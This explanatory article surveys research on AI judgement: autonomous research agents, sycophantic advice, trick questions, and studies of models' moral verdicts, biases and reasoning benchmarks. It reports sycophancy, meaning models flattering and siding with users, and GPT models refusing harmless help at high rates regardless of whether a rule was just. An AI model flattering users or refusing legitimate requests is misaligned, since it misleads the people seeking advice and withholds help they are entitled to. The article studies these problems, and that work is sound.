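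Both reviewers thought the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to their own early ideas, but objected to what the agents did next. David Africa called the experimental choices "bizarre" and thought the results came from decisions made after the fact. Viet Nguyen criticised the agents for concluding from a few failed methods that no method of that type could work. Both also found the papers hard to read.

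According to the logs, one agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected their drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

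Kirgis and colleagues suspect that some of this comes from training on human text. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it has learned from that text how long research takes people, and it seems to underestimate how much it can do.

Two papers are a very small sample. Even a system that succeeded three times in four would fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. At a 30% success rate, the median forecast of the project's collaborators, the chance of two failures would be 49%. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The original researchers had also worked for months, not days. Some of the evaluation's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

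A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, made better use of real data but failed in much the same way. The failures are therefore less likely to come from a fault in one model or program. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon an idea.

### Advice that agrees with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of a better answer. It can make personal advice bad, independently of any averaging of web text. Preference training can encourage it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

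In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers picked posts where readers had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer about half the time.

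A model that repeated the majority view on that forum would have told these people they were wrong. But the forum is only one source, and a private request for advice may resemble a conversation with a sympathetic friend more than a public vote. Prediction alone can also lead a model to agree with the user. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that base models already tended to repeat users' stated views, and that larger models did so more.

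Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such ratings, they will reward sycophantic answers despite these harms.

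In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. OpenAI attributed the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Since the update changed the post-training and not the public web, the episode is good evidence that post-training can make a model more sycophantic.

Ratings of advice are like the typhoid doctor's feedback. They arrive quickly and seem clear, but they measure whether the user liked the advice, and users give them weeks or years before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

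### Quick answers to trick questions

Psychologists study faulty intuition with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. Kahneman and Klein report error rates of about 50% at top American universities and 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

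Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models new puzzles of this type, along with questions containing a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, when it was Noah who did so. As the models before ChatGPT grew larger and better with language, they increasingly made the mistakes that people make. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided them, even when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning.

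The early trend resembles the finding that larger models repeated more popular misconceptions, and neither trend lasted. Post-training is a plausible reason for the change, but the ChatGPT models may also have differed in their pretraining, so the experiment isn't enough to establish the cause.

Models still have some trouble with trick questions in 2026. Kirgis and colleagues note that models have not reached the top of SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of these questions, although they have reached the top of much more technical tests. They relate this to a failure to question the premise of a request, which they also saw in the research agents. Developers can check the answers to these puzzles, so they can train models to avoid the traps. Training models to question a premise is harder when it turns out to be wrong only after months of work.

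### Text, feedback and approval

Forecasting is the strongest evidence against blaming models' poor judgement on their training text. The web is full of confident predictions that turned out wrong, yet models trained on it now forecast about as well as skilled people. They collect evidence and estimate probabilities, and don't have to repeat the most common prediction. Poor opinions in the training text therefore don't set a limit on a model's judgement, at least when the question has a definite answer within a few months.

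The research agents' results are harder to interpret. The agents did well at engineering, where an experiment either runs or crashes, but badly at deciding what was worth doing, where there is no quick test. A lack of feedback could explain this, but so could the training text. Published papers usually leave out abandoned attempts, so the text may contain few examples of a researcher giving up on a weak idea and starting again.

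For personal advice, the evidence points more directly to post-training. Sycophancy is still partly a feedback problem, because developers can find out immediately whether a user liked the answer but can't easily find out whether the user was right to leave a job. Training then rewards approval instead of good results. Following up with users a year later would give better feedback, but it wouldn't show what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

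## Moral questions

Knowing how a decision turned out doesn't settle whether it was morally right. Developers therefore have no obvious result to train a model's moral verdicts against, which seems to leave the model with the opinions in its corpus. The common argument then takes this form:

1. A model's moral verdicts follow common opinion.
2. Common opinion is an unreliable guide to what is right.

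Therefore a model's moral verdicts are unreliable.

These premises are not quite enough to support the conclusion. If models followed common opinion only on questions where it is right, their verdicts would be reliable even if common opinion were often wrong on other questions. It therefore matters which questions models and people agree on, as well as how often they agree.

### Where verdicts follow common opinion

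In 2021, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on people's moral judgements to judge new situations as people would. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, accept that Delphi modelled common intuitions well, but do not accept that it could reason about ethics. They cite a 2022 study by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, who found that language models could outscore people on ethics tests while making basic errors that people rarely make. Rewording a question without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

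Today's chatbots have had much broader training than Delphi. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compares their verdicts with people's, using posts from the Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a conflict. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, with an average of 42 direct replies each. Models tend to side with the narrator and may have memorised forum posts, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as an ordinary moral question. They kept only the versions that GPT-4o-mini never recognised as forum material. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

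The researchers measured the gap between the share of people who judged an act acceptable and the share of a model's answers that said the same. For example, the gap is 0.25 if 70% of people judge an act acceptable and a model gives that answer 95% of the time. Among the model families, the GPT models came closest to people, with an average gap of 0.25. Claude models averaged 0.28, and a mixed panel of models averaged 0.22. Models matched people well when over 90% of the people agreed. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for the panel.

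Much of this pattern arises because models tend to give the same answer repeatedly. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by at most 0.1 when 90% of people agree, but by 0.4 to 0.5 when only 50–60% do. The gap could therefore widen even if models share the majority's views. Someone who asks about a divided question will still tend to get only one side of it, and Russo and colleagues suspect that people need advice most on these questions, since most people already know the answer in clear-cut cases.

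The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in all the explanations into 60 types. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned inclusivity, communication and the welfare of children more often than the models did.

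Models can use a wider range of values when the prompt supplies them. Russo and colleagues drew sets of values at random, weighted by how often people mention each value on the topic, and told the models to reason from those. This improved the match with people by 64.3%. Giving the models an age and a gender to imitate helped much less.

### Biases that people don't share

Some of the models' moral verdicts don't come from common opinion. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In some, a person could cause a harm by acting or allow a greater one by doing nothing. Many people judge the harmful act more severely, which psychologists call *omission bias*. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

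The four models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, also had a bias towards the word "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more realistic, everyday dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither.

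Cheung and colleagues trace the biases to post-training. The chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the pretrained version had neither. Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments, also had neither. The comparison covers one family of models, so it is only some evidence about others. It does count against the idea that the models picked up these biases from opinions on the web, since the version closest to the web text lacked them.

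Language models also tend to answer "no" to questions that aren't about morality. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching English questions from neutral A/B options to yes/no options raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral verdicts. They conclude that earlier comparisons of models' moral views with people's don't hold up.

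Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, worked out how to separate a model's moral position from its habits of answering. Suppose a model gets the questions "Do you approve of this act?" and "Do you oppose it?" in separate conversations. Let p₊ be the probability that it endorses the act when endorsing means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when endorsing means answering "no". Then

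position = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

A model that answers "no" 90% of the time to both questions has p₊ = 0.1 and p₋ = 0.9. Its position is 0, so it favours neither side, and its bias is −0.8, a strong tendency to answer "no". Either question alone would have made it seem to have a firm moral view.

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, at various levels of reasoning. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the yes/no test, at −0.91 on a scale that ends at −1. Huang swapped the order of the options and attributed −0.70 of this bias to the answer word and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 and would have passed the test. But when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever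 the question proposed, whether approval or opposition.

Models seem to have fairly stable moral positions despite these habits. When they rated each course of action on a scale, their ratings were similar across different wordings. The ratings also agreed well with decisions the models stated in their own words and another model classified (median correlation 0.87). People who ask for advice usually get it in free text, so the yes/no bias probably affects them less than it affects researchers and automated safety checks.

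Premise 1 is therefore roughly true where people largely agree. Where they disagree, a model's answer depends partly on post-training and on the wording of the question, and neither is a reason to trust it more than common opinion.

### Common opinion as moral evidence

Moral philosophers disagree about premise 2. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), treated the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people as the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science. People reject a theory that implies torturing a child for fun is acceptable, because they are surer that this is wrong than they are of any theory. On this view, a model that has learned what people widely believe has also learned a good deal about what is right.

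Condorcet's theorem supports the same conclusion if people judge independently and are right more often than not. Both conditions are doubtful in ethics, because people learn their moral views from the same families, schools and religions, and a whole group may benefit from the wrong answer. Ross also limited his data to reflective people, so a model would have to give their writing more weight than the rest of its training text.

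Shared intuitions can also conflict. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, but fewer would push a person onto the tracks to stop it. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced this kind of difference. Some philosophers think the difference reveals a sound principle against using people as tools, while others think the physical contact merely upsets us, and counting opinions won't settle which view is right.

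The American philosopher John Rawls described a way to work through such conflicts in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We begin with judgements that we make calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we find less convincing, and continue until they fit together. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Public text gives a model many starting judgements, and examples of revision in court rulings, philosophy and ordinary arguments. But this procedure gives a judgement no extra weight for being common. A model that only reported the usual verdict would be repeating a starting judgement without testing it, whereas one that can reason about principles might go on to revise it. Critics of Rawls object that someone who starts with prejudices may only make them more consistent.

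A cultural relativist would reject premise 2. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict argued in 1934 that to call something morally good is to say that one's society habitually approves of it. If she was right, common opinion within a society largely determines what is right there. The problem for a model would then be that its corpus mixes societies in very unequal proportions. Olmo 3's developers, for example, filtered out web pages in languages other than English. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere. A relativist would expect such a model to be right for some users and wrong for others, and would want it to check which community's standards apply.

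Relativism has trouble explaining reformers who seem to have been right when their societies disagreed with them. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and many refused women the vote. A model trained on the public text of 1750 would probably have described slaveholding as acceptable. Today's majority may be making mistakes just as serious, perhaps in how it treats animals, and a model trained on today's text would tend to repeat them.

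This history is also weaker evidence against common opinion than it appears. We are confident that those majorities were wrong because we trust a judgement that nearly everyone now shares. Past errors show that common opinion is fallible, but we couldn't have recognised them if it were worthless. Abolitionists won support partly by appealing to principles that their opponents already held, and a modern corpus contains the abolitionists' arguments. Unlike a model that always gave the majority verdict, a model that could follow an argument might have sided with the abolitionists.

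Russo and colleagues found that models agree with people most closely when nearly everyone agrees, which makes the historical objection more pressing. Ross would trust the verdicts in these cases most, but a shared mistake would also be hardest to notice in them.

### Predicting verdicts and weighing reasons

Whether a model could side with the reformers depends on its *moral competence*, the ability to recognise, weigh and act on moral reasons. Kilov and colleagues distinguish this from predicting what people will say. They draw a comparison with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

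Most research has tested prediction. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models published from 2020 to mid-2025:

| What the paper tests | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Whether verdicts match a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| The model's justifications | 33 | 48% |
| Whether verdicts are consistent | 28 | 41% |
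| How the model weighs the relevant features of a case | 23 | 33% |
| Whether verdicts are reasonable, even if they differ from the reference | 10 | 15% |
| Whether the model notices that it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

Snoswell and colleagues think that reference answers are usually a mistake, because reasonable people can disagree about moral questions and there is often no single correct answer. They also object that nearly all test cases come with the morally important facts already picked out. In life, people have to notice those facts among many others. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information to search.

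Kilov and colleagues had tried to correct both faults. In their first experiment, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, analysed 12 cases from published tests. Each had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and identify what further information would be useful. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each case. Then 590 other people compared answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. The researchers used these choices to calculate a score β for each model, with the score for human answers set at zero. The chance that a model's answer is preferred to the human one is σ(β), where σ is the sigmoid function.

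No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o had the highest score for identifying relevant features, at 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases with irrelevant details and no morally loaded words. Three models now did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to −0.35, which corresponds to a 41% chance of winning. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions. This would fit a system trained on a lot of moral argument but with less practice at picking out the details that call for it.

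The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both papers, now considers the 12 cases too few. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, 2026) describes a later test with 1,000 cases, to which his group added irrelevant details, surrounding chat and other distractions. Models picked out much the same features as before, although a very small model failed badly. However, a model that missed the same important fact both times would also look consistent.

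Models that notice the right facts may not judge them consistently either. A 2026 study by Shaw, Hahn and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Lazar's group used distractions from that study in its own test. The two results are compatible if models still list the relevant features but weigh them differently.

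### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, is a much larger test of moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, and philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each. The 500 public cases have 10 to 30 criteria apiece, weighted by importance. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, helps the person deal with the dilemma and avoids harmful advice. A model writes an analysis, and an automated judge decides whether it meets each criterion.

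In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) regraded the original answers and added newer models. The scores of the 13 models looked disappointing, ranging from 63.4 to 75.1 with an average of 70.9. GPT-5.4 scored 70.2, hardly more than the small Gemma 3 4B at 69.7.

Zhu and Lazar object that nobody knows whether 70 is a bad score, because no people wrote analyses under the same conditions. The philosophers instead listed what a good analysis should contain. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the philosophers' instructions and had the same automated judge check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each model's list. The table gives the scores, weighted by importance, for 100 cases.

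| Model | Score for its own analysis | Philosophers' points in its list of criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Models also listed points that the philosophers left out. In 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unique points, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. The models' total combines results from 11 models, each compared with the same human lists.

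Finally, they examined the criteria. The philosophers were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 classified 44% as too specific. Some combined two demands, such as "suitable and humane". After GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

MoReBench has no human baseline, which is a serious problem for the pessimistic reading of its results. If philosophers writing a single analysis would also score 70, the models' results are no cause for concern. Zhu and Lazar also make a good case that models have learned most of the considerations that philosophers raise.

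Their evidence that models reason well is weaker. An adviser has to decide which considerations matter most, and a model can list them all without doing that. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its own analyses scored far lower. Either this kind of moral knowledge is easy to acquire or the test can't distinguish a skilled reasoner from a model that only names the usual considerations.

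More general criteria are also easier to meet, so scores were likely to rise whether or not the old criteria were faulty. Some of the specific criteria may have captured what mattered in a case. The points that only philosophers listed were more often about particular consequences, such as effects on someone's career or on an institution. The points that only models listed were often about how to present an answer, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or offering practical steps. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of these may not count as moral considerations, and that their method can't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

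Their study answers the claim that MoReBench shows that models are bad at moral reasoning, but it doesn't establish that models are good at it. Establishing that would require people and models to analyse the same cases under the same instructions, with graders who can assess each argument as a whole.

### Ratings of moral advice

Asking people to rate advice is simpler, and models do well by this measure. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

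Such ratings are weak evidence of moral competence. Lazar points out that length and style affect them, and models write long, well-organised answers. Readers may also prefer agreeable advice, as people do when they discuss their own conflicts with a sycophantic model. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, judges rated professional philosophers no higher than other people on any of the five tasks. The philosophers may have been no better, or the judges may have been unable to recognise better reasoning.

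Ratings are especially unhelpful for assessing the argument about common opinion, because if ordinary people's moral views are unreliable, so is their approval of a model's advice. For example, an adviser who eloquently defended slavery in 1750 might have received excellent ratings.

Snoswell and colleagues propose judging whether an answer is reasonable instead, which only partly avoids this problem. Lazar counts an answer as reasonable if it is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range, so common opinion no longer determines which answer is right but still helps determine which answers are allowed. Lazar, who draws on Rawls, accepts that this standard allows some unpleasant views, such as a morality based on selfish non-interference. He thinks such views may be tolerable in a person but asks whether we should accept them in a far more powerful AI. He would still rather limit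 what such a system may do, as liberals limit the state, than train it to follow one demanding account of moral truth.

### How good reasoning could come from mixed text

Lazar thinks the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human. (OpenAI is among the funders of his research.) He therefore asks why models learn good moral reasoning when their training data also contains so much bad reasoning. He leaves the question open, but several answers are possible.

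Pretraining may teach a model to imitate both good and bad reasoners, and post-training may then select one of the good ones. This fits the account of chatbots as characters, and an experiment by Lazar's group gives it some support. The researchers wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that became steadily more desirable, as they would if a charity saved one life, then five, then twenty. Models repeatedly chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The base model GLM 4.5 scored 10% for coherence, while the best post-trained models scored 70–80%.

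Post-training may also teach moral reasoning directly. Anthropic trains Claude with a long document about the character it should have, and Lazar suspects that this training explains some of Claude's success. Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that even small models pick up the relevant considerations from pretraining, and that post-training teaches them to select and organise what they know.

But post-training can also introduce faults, as the bias towards "no" suggests. Lazar's group tested whether models would help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules when helping would harm nobody. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. Grok helped with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames the refusals on training models to comply with authority, rather than on an inability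 to recognise bad rules.

Another possible answer is that sound moral reasoning is more consistent than unsound reasoning. Bad arguments would then partly cancel out, as the blunders of weak chess players did, but a prejudice that many writers share would not.

These explanations imply different behaviour on unfamiliar questions. If a model has learned general principles, its judgements should stay coherent when the subject changes. In the ladder experiment, however, models were more coherent on statements close to the subjects of their alignment training than on others. Lazar's group plans to test his hypothesis that the assistant's character doesn't extend far beyond that training, and that elsewhere the model falls back on the jumble of characters it learned from its corpus.
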